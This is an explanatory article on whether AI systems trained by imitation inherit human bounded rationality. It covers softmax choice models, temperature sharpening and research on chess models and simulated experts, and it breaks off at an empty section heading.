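# Do AI systems trained on human behaviour inherit human bounded rationality?

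## Bounded rationality, noisy choice and learning by imitation

Many AI systems learn by imitation. Developers collect what people have written or done and train a program to predict it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get most of their knowledge this way, from text by millions of writers. Those writers misremembered things, guessed, reasoned badly and typed the wrong word, and the text preserves all of it. Economists and psychologists have studied such shortcomings since the 1950s as bounded rationality. The question is whether a system trained on human choices acquires these shortcomings along with the knowledge.

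Whether a program that imitates people will repeat their errors depends on the kind of error. Suppose a program learns chess only by predicting the moves in a million games between club players, who have a few years' practice but still lose pieces by oversight. In one position, 60 of every 100 players find the right move, 30 play a natural-looking move that loses a pawn, and 10 leave the queen where the opponent can take it. The program may copy these frequencies and lose its queen ten times in a hundred. Or it may choose the most common move each time and play better than nearly all the players, since they blunder in different places. But in other positions most club players fall into the same trap, so the most common move is the mistake.

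### What bounded rationality means

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He was challenging economic theory's perfectly rational agent, who knows every available option, can work out what follows from each, and ranks the results on a single scale of utility (a number for how good the chooser considers an outcome). In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) listed three ways real people fall short of this: they do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about relevant outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences.

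Simon met the problem in the 1930s in Milwaukee, where the school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. The two managers seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. In textbook economics, they should have moved money until the last dollar did equal good on either side, but nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. So each manager relied on a goal he could see. The public works manager saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation manager saw it as a place where children played with adult guidance.

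Simon argued that people who cannot optimise search until they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. They have an aspiration level, examine options as they turn up, and take the first that meets it. The aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Chess shows why some shortcut of this kind is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Simon's calculation that a player who wanted the provably best move would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

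A shortcut can be sensible when thinking takes time and effort. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, under the strict theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. But a machine trained on human choices may pick up a shortcut that suited a person's limits without having the same limits.

In what follows, bounded rationality means choosing with limited time, information and computation, so that choices fall short of the best available.

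### Bias and noise

Shortfalls of this kind come in two forms, and nearly everything later turns on the difference.

A bias is a systematic error that pushes choices in the same direction each time, or in many people at once. After television news has shown the wreckage of an airliner, viewers overestimate the chance that a commercial flight will crash. Because they err in the same direction rather than at random around the true figure, polling more of them doesn't correct the estimate.

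Noise is random variation in choice when the situation is the same. For example, someone asked repeatedly which of two nearly equally loud sounds is louder will give different answers from trial to trial. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) recounts that mathematical psychologists built the first theories of random choice on experiments like this, in which answers followed the difference in intensity but were somewhat random when the difference was small. Noise of this sort averages out across many people. If each of 101 listeners is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

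The same error can be bias in one sample and something closer to noise in another. Simon and a colleague once gave business executives a written case and asked for the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, and manufacturing executives a problem of internal organisation. A group of sales managers would therefore agree with one another and still share a slant, which averaging across a more mixed group might partly cancel. How much error averaging removes depends on who is in the group, including when the group is people who post on the internet.

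Calling a choice an error also presupposes a standard. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) distinguishes two: agreement with an answer key that somebody has drawn up, and coherence among the chooser's own decisions. A person can meet either standard without meeting the other. Even with a standard chosen, it is debatable whether some well-known "biases" are errors. In experiments, people typically give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. This is an error if people overestimate how bad the loss will feel, but a preference if they simply care more about losses, in which case a system that copied it would be representing them accurately.

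### The softmax rule

To reason about noisy choice at all precisely one needs a formula, and one formula dominates the field. Under softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, a person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its utility). Written out, with u_i for the utility of option i:

P(i) = exp(β·u_i) / Σ_j exp(β·u_j)

The denominator sums over all available options so that the probabilities add up to one. β is the choice precision. When β = 0, every option is equally likely, whatever its utility. As β grows very large, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one.

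For example, someone who must cross a city can borrow a friend's bicycle (utility 2), take a taxi (utility 1) or walk (utility 0). With β = 1, the three weights are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, which sum to about 11.11. Dividing each weight by the sum gives choice probabilities of 66.5% for the bicycle, 24.5% for the taxi and 9.0% for walking. The expected utility is 2 × 0.665 + 1 × 0.245, or about 1.58, compared with 2 for someone who always chooses the best option and 1 for someone who chooses uniformly at random.

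| β | Bicycle (2) | Taxi (1) | Walking (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 1.85 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.99 |

Whenever β is positive, the rule makes mistakes that lose little utility more likely than mistakes that lose a lot, which is a large part of its appeal. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Helzner therefore fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 before estimating the precision of anyone's choices.

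One origin of the rule is a 1959 proposal by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that people choose each option with probability proportional to a positive weight. In the simplest version the weight is the payoff, so payoffs of 3 and 1 give probabilities of 75% and 25%. Goeree and colleagues explain that this version did not last in economics because it breaks down when payoffs are negative, and because adding the same constant to every payoff, which should change nothing, changes the probabilities. Using the exponential of the payoff as the weight fixes both problems. The economist Daniel McFadden arrived at the same formula in 1974 as a statistical model of how individuals choose among a few distinct alternatives. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied the formula to game theory. In its model, players choose noisily according to expected utility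 and expect others to choose noisily too. As the noise shrinks to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

### Two justifications

McFadden derived this formula from random utility, which offers a reason people might follow it rather than another formula with a similar shape. Each time a person chooses, every option's utility receives a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and all come from the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice frequencies follow softmax exactly. A larger spread in the disturbances means a smaller β.

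The derivation does not specify whether the disturbances are slips of perception or attention, or good reasons that the observer cannot see, such as walking because it was a fine day. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often assume the second. A record of human behaviour can therefore make people's choices look noisier than they were.

The theory also depends on the disturbances being independent and drawn from the same distribution for every option. Without those conditions, it can fit almost any pattern of choices. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with two options worth 1 and 2. If the worse option usually receives a bonus of 2 but sometimes a large penalty, so that its average disturbance is zero, it is chosen most of the time. A disturbance that regularly favours one option is in effect a bias, and the standard softmax rule excludes it by assumption.

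The other justification comes from research on how robots can learn what people want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some satisfactory amount ε on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would add further assumptions about her. Maximising entropy subject to a fixed average always gives exponential weights, so the result is softmax, with β falling as ε rises. In the example above, the split 66.5 / 24.5 / 9.0 is the most spread out of all the ways to divide trips between bicycle, taxi and walking that average 1.58.

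Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that satisficing and softmax choice are equivalent, because their satisficer meets a target on average, whereas Simon's stops at the first option that is good enough. If Simon's chooser has an aspiration level of 1 and the three ways of crossing the city come to mind in random order, she takes the bicycle half the time and the taxi half the time, for an average of 1.5, and never walks. A softmax chooser with the same average (β of about 0.83) walks on nearly 12% of trips. The gap widens if the taxi always comes to mind first, because Simon's chooser then takes it every time, even though the bicycle is better. No positive value of β can represent this bias, which comes from her limited search.

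Softmax can also be derived from limits on thinking. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun in which softmax is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent among its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. This derivation is closer to Simon's concern with computation, although it too assumes that effort improves choices in one smooth and rather convenient way.

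### Where the rule fails

The best-known failure of the softmax model concerns a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the odds between two options depend only on those two. In the example, the odds of taking a taxi rather than walking are e to 1, and under softmax they stay e to 1 if the bicycle is removed. Human choices often violate this principle when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Softmax now gives each vehicle a probability of one third, so driving falls from 50% to 33%. A real commuter would more likely keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses, which changes the odds of car against red bus from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. The softmax model satisfies the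 principle, so Cundy and Filan are wrong to describe it as a violation.

A more everyday failure is that people do not choose from the full list of options. Cundy and Filan illustrate this with someone who habitually takes taxis or walks, and who might never think of borrowing a bicycle even if it is the fastest way. Softmax over all three options would predict that she cycles two times in three, when in fact she never does. An observer who trusted the formula might conclude that she greatly enjoys taking taxis.

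In a softmax model with a positive β, the best option is always the single most probable one, so the model represents noise around sound judgement. To represent a bias, one has to change something else in the model, such as the utilities, the beliefs behind them, or the set of options the person considers.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning means training a system to predict and reproduce what demonstrators do. Demonstrators are the people, or simulated people, whose behaviour serves as the training data. In the chess example, they are the club players. For a language model, they are the writers of its training text, and the behaviour is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

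During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The developers' program then calculates a penalty, the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether the writer was right, so if a writer gets a sum wrong, the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting the wrong answer.

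A model that has had only this training, on a large body of text, is called a base model, and it continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions, or a reasoning model that works through problems at length, through further training called post-training, which combines several methods. They train the model on example answers written by people, which is still imitation, but of more careful demonstrators. They also ask people to rate answers, or to choose the better of two, and train the model towards what the raters favour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The score may come from a system trained on those human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a mathematical answer is correct.

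Human limits can enter through more than one kind of training signal. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have done, and a comparison as a choice between two options. They model both with the same softmax formula. People who rate text in a hurry are as boundedly rational as people who write it in a hurry. The result of an automatic check on an attempt, however, doesn't depend on what people usually do.

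A trained model produces text by drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities. The user or developer can adjust how random the draw is by setting the sampling temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. Lower values make the most likely token more probable, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

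Sampling temperature is easily confused with β, but Helzner distinguishes them. β, or choice precision, describes how closely a person's choices follow utility. Sampling temperature changes a model's output probabilities, whatever those probabilities reflect, so lowering it makes a common falsehood more frequent just as it does a common truth.

The question of whether AI systems inherit human bounded rationality divides into three. Consider a chess program trained on club players' games. The first question is whether it copies their bias, falling into the same traps that most of them fall into. The second is whether it copies their noise, blundering its queen about as often and as unpredictably as they do. The third is whether it is limited to their ability or can play better than they do. The answer to one does not settle the others. A program that always made the players' most common move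 would have none of their noise but would fall into every trap they share, and it might still beat almost any of them over a full game.

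## Theory: which human errors an ideal imitator copies

Simple mathematics can largely determine which human errors an ideal imitator copies. An ideal imitator has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of probabilities. No real model is ideal, but the ideal case shows which errors follow from the training itself, regardless of the model's limits.

### What minimising the penalty produces

Suppose 60 of every 100 club players find the right move in a chess position, 30 lose a pawn and 10 lose the queen. A program that predicts exactly those frequencies gets an average cross-entropy penalty of 0.90. A program that puts 98% on the right move and 1% on each mistake gets an average penalty of 1.85, because four players in ten make one of the mistakes and the penalty each time is 4.6. The second program would therefore score much worse in training, even though it would play much better chess.

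The general result takes one line of algebra. Let p(y) be the share of demonstrators who choose y in some situation, and q(y) the probability that the program predicts. The average penalty is then

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right depends only on how much the demonstrators vary, so the program cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive for any other q. The program therefore gets the lowest penalty by reproducing the demonstrators' frequencies, including those of their mistakes.

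Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use this to prove a limit on imitation. They assume k demonstrators who all face the same range of situations, each equally likely to have produced any given example. If f_i(y|x) is the probability that demonstrator i chooses y in situation x, the ideal imitator learns the plain average:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y|x)

They measure quality by giving each choice a reward. Expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by probabilities, so averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so an imitator that samples from what it has learned, at τ = 1, never beats the best demonstrator (their Proposition 1).

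Suppose three people each choose whether to cross the city by bicycle, by taxi or on foot. They all assign these options the same utilities of 2, 1 and 0, respectively, but their values of β are 0, 1 and 5. Their expected utilities are 1.00, 1.58 and 1.99. An imitator of all three gets 1.52, which is less than two of the people get.

The imitator's choices do not follow the softmax rule for those utilities either, even though each person's do, because a mixture of softmax choosers is generally not a softmax chooser. The imitator cycles on 66.4% of trips, takes a taxi on 19.5% and walks on 14.1%. The two gaps in utility are equal, so softmax would give the same odds for bicycle against taxi as for taxi against walking, but the odds are 3.4 to 1 and 1.4 to 1. Someone who fitted the softmax formula to these choices would conclude that the first gap was nearly four times the second.

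Also, the derivation determines the imitator's predictions only for situations that occur in the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that chess data are very unlikely to cover the positions that arise after about move 15. The imitator's predictions for those positions depend on how the model generalises.

### When a lower sampling temperature helps

As τ approaches zero, the imitator takes the most common choice every time, which amounts to a vote among the demonstrators. By Proposition 2, the imitator beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if this vote does. The proof uses only the fact that the imitator's expected reward approaches the vote's as τ falls. Whether the imitator beats the best demonstrator therefore depends on whether the most common choice is good, and Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which it is.

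In Proposition 3, a single demonstrator picks at random on a fraction ρ of occasions and makes the best choice on the rest. As long as ρ is below 1, the best choice is still her most common one, because her random picks are spread evenly over all the options. A program trained on one erratic person can therefore choose better than that person does.

Proposition 4 concerns specialists who are perfect in one part of a subject and guess at random in the rest. Say ten of them answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and each has mastered a different tenth of the syllabus. On any question one of them knows the answer and nine guess, so the right option receives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5% of the answers, and each wrong option receives 22.5%. At τ = 1 the imitator scores 32.5%, the same as each specialist scores over the whole syllabus. At τ = 0.5 it scores 41%, at τ = 0.1 about 93%,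 and near zero it gets everything right. This improvement depends on the guesses being evenly spread. If the nine who don't know all chose the same wrong option, an imitator with τ near zero would give that option every time.

*Transcendence* defines temperature in an unusual way. The standard method divides the model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) by τ, which has the same effect as raising the probabilities to the power 1/τ. Zhang and colleagues instead make the sampled probabilities proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is the learned probability itself. At τ = 1, their formula turns the chess players' 60 / 30 / 10 into 42.6 / 31.6 / 25.8, so it does not return the learned distribution. The paper's propositions still hold because both formulas converge on the most common choice as τ approaches zero, but a given temperature, such as 0.5, produces different probabilities under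 the two formulas.

### Sharpening with and without a shared bias

An imitator of a softmax demonstrator learns choice probabilities proportional to exp(β × utility). Sampling at temperature τ raises these probabilities to the power 1/τ, making them proportional to exp((β/τ) × utility). An imitator of a β = 1 chooser, sampled at τ = 0.5, therefore behaves like a β = 2 chooser.

Now suppose that the demonstrator overvalues the taxi by 1.5, perhaps because she always forgets about traffic. She chooses as if the utilities of the bicycle, the taxi and walking were 2, 2.5 and 0, when they are really 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the imitator's choices in both cases, in the same order, with their true expected utility.

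| τ | Unbiased demonstrator | Expected utility | Biased demonstrator | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5 / 24.5 / 9.0% | 1.58 | 35.9 / 59.2 / 4.9% | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 86.7 / 11.7 / 1.6% | 1.85 | 26.8 / 72.7 / 0.5% | 1.26 |
| near 0 | 100 / 0 / 0% | 2.00 | 0 / 100 / 0% | 1.00 |

Sharpening eventually makes the imitator of the unbiased chooser always pick the best option, but it lowers the expected utility of the biased chooser's imitator to 1.00, no better than choosing at random. Sharpening still removes some noise in the biased case, because the imitator stops walking. At τ = 0.9 this raises expected utility slightly, from 1.311 to 1.313, but at lower τ the loss from choosing taxis more often outweighs the gain.

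A bias becomes entrenched in this way only if it changes which option is chosen most often. The bicycle is really worth 1 more than the taxi, so if the demonstrator overvalued the taxi by only 0.9, cycling would still be her most common choice, and an imitator at very low temperature would always cycle. The proportion of demonstrators who share a bias also matters. Suppose that some overvalue the taxi by 1.5 and the rest are unbiased, all with β = 1. The bicycle remains the most common choice until about 64% of the demonstrators have the bias. Beyond that point, an imitator at very low temperature switches from always cycling to always taking a taxi.

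Zhang and colleagues describe the benefit of low temperature as "the removal of diverse human biases and errors". The word "diverse" is essential because a vote cancels only the biases that differ from person to person.

### Tokens and whole answers

These examples treat a choice as a single step. A language model's answer takes many tokens, and the program applies the temperature to each token separately, which is not the same as applying it to the whole answer. Suppose 100 people are asked who wrote *The Tenant of Wildfell Hall*. Forty correctly answer Anne Brontë, twenty answer George Eliot, twenty George Gissing and twenty George Meredith. Anne Brontë is the most common answer, but George is the most common first name, so an imitator that produces one name at a time, at a temperature near zero, always starts with George and never answers Anne Brontë.

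Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the token temperature. Sharpening whole answers means raising the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaling once. With α = 2, Anne Brontë gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three Georges together get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so her share rises from 40% to 57%. At the matching token temperature, 0.5, the Georges' probabilities are added before squaring, which gives them a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 against her 0.16, so her share falls to 31%.

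Exact sharpening of whole answers is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible answer, but approximations can still help a good deal. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, solved 66.8% of 250 test problems when it generated one answer, and 79.2% when a sampler drew on sixteen candidates to approximate whole-answer sharpening. It is uncertain how much of that gain the theory explains, since *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers do not draw accurately from the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Whole-answer sharpening also still favours the most common answer, so if all sixty of the mistaken people had written George Eliot, it would return George Eliot.

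### Who writes about what

Proposition 1 assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have written about everything. In reality lawyers write more about law than dentists do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop the assumption, so that the weight on each demonstrator varies with the situation:

f̄(y|x) = Σ_i g(i|x) f_i(y|x)

Here g(i|x) is the probability that a text about x came from demonstrator i. Their Theorem 2.1 covers two demonstrators, a and b. An ideal imitator can beat both of them at τ = 1 only if

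E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r_a(x) is the expected reward of a's answers to x and E is the average over the test questions. Roughly, each of them has to write more on the questions where he or she is the better of the two. The proof is short. The imitator differs from a only in the share of its answers that it takes from b, so it beats a only if E[g(b|x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x))] is positive. By the same reasoning it beats b only if E[g(a|x)(r_a(x) − r_b(x))] is positive. Adding the two gives the theorem.

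Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test that is half law and half medicine, each scores 60%. If each writes half of the text in each field, their imitator also scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, without any sharpening.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer also gets 60% of the medical questions right, compared with the doctor's 70%. The condition still holds, with an average of 0.21. But the imitator now scores 73% and the lawyer alone 75%, because the doctor's poor legal answers lower the imitator's score more than his slightly better medical answers raise it.

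Selection in who writes the training text can correct an error that majority voting cannot. Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it. Suppose nine people in ten hold the same false belief about inheritance law. If everyone wrote about it equally, the false belief would make up 90% of the text, and a model sampled at a low temperature would repeat it almost every time. If the one in ten who know better write 60% of the text, the correct answer becomes the most common one, and a low temperature makes the model more likely to give it. If the misinformed write most of the text, a low temperature makes the error more likely.

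Abreu and colleagues describe another way a model can outperform the people it imitates. Suppose one writer knows which company someone works for, and another knows which city that company has its head office in. A model trained on both writers' text might be able to say which city the person's employer has its head office in, although neither writer could. The averaging argument does not cover this case, because the question never occurs in training. Whether the model succeeds depends on whether learning how facts combine is simpler than memorising each combination.

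### Must a good model of text contain people's biases?

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that harmful biases are inevitable in such models as developers now build them. A language model is good to the extent that its probabilities match those of human text. People's mental processes produce that text, and he thinks it would be astonishing if a model matched it so well without capturing much of those processes. They include grammar and a sense of how objects behave, but also racial and sexual stereotypes and a readiness to treat misinformation as fact, and training rewards the model for capturing all of them.

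Resnik illustrates the problem with three statements that are statistically true of nurses in America. They work in health care, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second just happens to be true, and nobody minds if a person or program relies on it. The third also just happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. According to Resnik, a model trained only on the distribution of words has no basis for telling the three apart. He uses "bias" to cover more than systematic error, since the guess at the party is offensive even where the statistics support it.

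For an ideal imitator, his conclusion about outputs follows directly from the cross-entropy result, without any claim about how writers think. If a stereotype changes what people write, the model with the lowest penalty reproduces that change.

Resnik's claim that the model cannot tell the statements apart is much weaker. Writers treat them differently, so a model that predicts writers well must do so too. After "my brother is a nurse", the next pronoun is usually "he", so a model that treated "woman" as part of the meaning of "nurse" would be penalised in training. People also write at length about which assumptions are offensive. Resnik answers that a model may describe such a distinction correctly while its internal representations ignore it, and he cites evidence that models trained to avoid overt racism remain prejudiced against speakers of African American English. That evidence is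 a reason not to trust a model's account of itself, but it doesn't show that the distinction is missing, and Resnik concedes that he has no proof that it is.

### Predicting people and being like them

A model that can predict a biased writer need not be biased in everything it produces. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), a blog post about OpenAI's GPT models, builds a larger argument on this difference between predicting a writer and being like one. It argues against the idea that training a model on human text creates no pressure for it to become more capable than the people who wrote the text.

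Someone can write the line "3233 = 61 × 53" just by multiplying 61 by 53. A model that has read as far as the equals sign has to factor 3233 to predict the rest, which is harder, and no known method can do this when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the outcome.

This is compatible with Proposition 1, under which an imitator at τ = 1 cannot beat its best demonstrator, because the limit in that proposition is the quality of the demonstrator's text, given the text before it. The person who wrote "3233 =" continues correctly every time because she knew the factors before she began the line. She is therefore a perfect demonstrator of factoring 3233, even though she may be unable to factor it herself. People write with calculators, laboratories, editors and hindsight, so the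 limit can be far above what any of them could do unaided.

Yudkowsky compares an imitator of human error to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he will make. She can play them convincingly without being prone to them. The formula from Abreu and colleagues shows how an ideal imitator would do the same, by using the text so far as evidence about who is writing. Suppose two people write equal numbers of sums, one of them getting 95% right and the other 50%. Before seeing any of the writer's answers, their imitator gets a sum right 72.5% of the time. After three correct answers, the probability that the careful person is writing is 87%, and the imitator gets the next sum right 89% of the time. After three wrong answers, the writer is almost certainly the careless one, and the imitator gets the next sum right only 50% of the time. Resnik can therefore be right that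 a good model of text has to represent people's biases, even though how often it displays them depends on the text it is continuing.

Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls the models' training task "harder than being an actual human". A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the comparison makes no sense, because human brains also predict what they will sense next and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that imitation can produce abilities beyond the writers' own, which the commenter had already accepted. Other commenters noted that the lowest possible penalty is little guide to what a real model achieves. Both objections seem right. The factoring example shows that imitators need not be limited to the writers' abilities, but it is no evidence that any particular model has exceeded them.

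Real models also have limits of their own, which can produce errors that no demonstrator made. Yudkowsky points out that GPT-4 had to predict, in a fixed number of steps per token, text that people had spent hours or days writing. A commenter on the post described ChatGPT playing chess and writing its own commentary. It would eventually write that a queen had been captured when it had not, and then choose moves as if it had. An ideal imitator of chess books would not do this, because the books rarely contain such a mistake.

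## Experiments that train imitators on weak players and fallible experts

In theory, an imitator that always gives the most common response outperforms its demonstrators when they make different errors, but repeats the errors that most of them share. To test this, researchers need demonstrators whose ability they can measure. Ability is very hard to measure in ordinary text, so most of the experiments use chess, where every regular player has a rating, or invented facts, where the experimenter decides what each expert knows.

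### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues trained three language models, called ChessFormer, on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each had 50 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), which is tiny by current standards. The three models were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. These are not strong players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that the mean rating on Lichess was 1525 and that only 5% of players were below 1000.

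The models were trained on games written as lines of notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", and learned to predict each line one character at a time. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. To rate a model, Zhang and colleagues played it 300 times against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, set to three reduced strengths. They repeated this test at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

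At τ = 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, which fits the theoretical limit on imitators that sample at τ = 1. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

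The temperature here applies to each character rather than each move, but the size of the improvement suggests that this difference seldom matters much in chess.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games played at τ = 0.001 by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. For each of the model's moves, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at τ = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised that chance from 37.80% to 39.95% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. They conclude that the lower temperature makes the model play much better in a few positions rather than slightly better in all of them.

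We would expect this if lowering the temperature removes blunders. Suppose one player in ten leaves the queen where the opponent can take it, and losing the queen lowers the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. An imitator at τ = 1 makes the same blunder one time in ten, which lowers its chance of winning by 5 points on average. At a temperature near zero, it avoids that loss. The temperature hardly matters where several moves are about equally good. But a game lasts dozens of moves and one blunder can lose it, so a player who stops making rare blunders can gain a lot of rating. Even at τ = 0.001, the model chose Stockfish's preferred move only 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at τ = 1. Many of its other moves were presumably good enough, but it still played at club level, with fewer blunders.

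Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players up to 1500 failed to improve on them because a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player with added noise, whereas a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player with added noise. On this view, 1500-rated players are held back largely by something they all lack, which a vote among them cannot supply. As evidence, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating caps.

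That evidence is thin. They could measure variety only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mostly openings and endgames, whereas many blunders happen in the middle of the game. Variety also doesn't necessarily indicate error, since players may choose different moves because several are good. And all three models ended up at about 1500, as would happen if a 50-million-parameter model that never sees the board cannot play much better than that, whatever its data. Training a model of the same size on much stronger players would help to show whether the data or the model set the limit. The results for the lower caps don't depend on this question, because those models clearly played better than anyone they had learned from.

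### Simulated experts with known gaps

Abreu and colleagues invented both the experts and the world they wrote about, so they could control the experts' errors completely. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that a model could not have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert received a copy of the network in which some facts were wrong. For example, an expert might believe that a person was born in the wrong fictional country. Abreu and colleagues then generated paragraphs of simple sentences stating what the experts believed, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs.

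In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled at temperature τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

The number of experts matters because each expert keeps repeating their own false beliefs, however much they write. With five experts, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) that none of them knows a given fact, in which case no amount of their text would supply it. With 100 experts, about 20 know it, while the other 80 give wrong answers spread across many names. If just 21 of the 80 gave the same wrong answer, it would outnumber the correct one. Such agreement was rare in this experiment because Abreu and colleagues drew each expert's errors independently.

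They designed another experiment with the more realistic case in mind, in which people outside a field share its common misconceptions. They divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of some of them, amounting to 1% or 10% of the whole network. A parameter α controlled how far the experts kept to subjects they knew. An expert who knew a fraction s of an area wrote down each fact in it with probability

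αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts never write about areas in which they know nothing, but at α = 0.8 they write about those areas a fifth as often as about areas they know fully. This difference has a large effect when experts know little. Suppose an expert knows 1% of the facts perfectly and nothing else. Everything she writes is true at α = 1, but less than 5% of it is true at α = 0.8, because she sometimes writes about the 99% she doesn't know.

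The model's accuracy rose as α approached 1, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect, although each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts. Abreu and colleagues conclude that varied expertise can overcome shared misconceptions. Their method does not fully test this, because it still gives each expert different errors. Some of the improvement could therefore come from ordinary voting among experts who make different errors. A direct test would give the same false belief to everyone outside a field and then vary how much they wrote about it.

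The hardest experiment required the model to combine facts from different experts, such as one person's employer and that employer's home city. This time the experts wrote nothing false. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and included 80,000 examples of a single expert combining two facts from her own area. The model learned nearly all the individual facts but correctly combined facts across areas only 34% of the time. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the most frequent answer of the right kind, would have scored about 20%.

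More varied wording in the training text raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the employer's name as an intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Once the model has written the name, the remaining question is one that some expert has already answered. The training text contained no false statements, so the remaining errors came from the model's difficulty in using what it had learned. A researcher who saw only the wrong answers could easily mistake this difficulty for inherited ignorance.

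### Models built to reproduce human play

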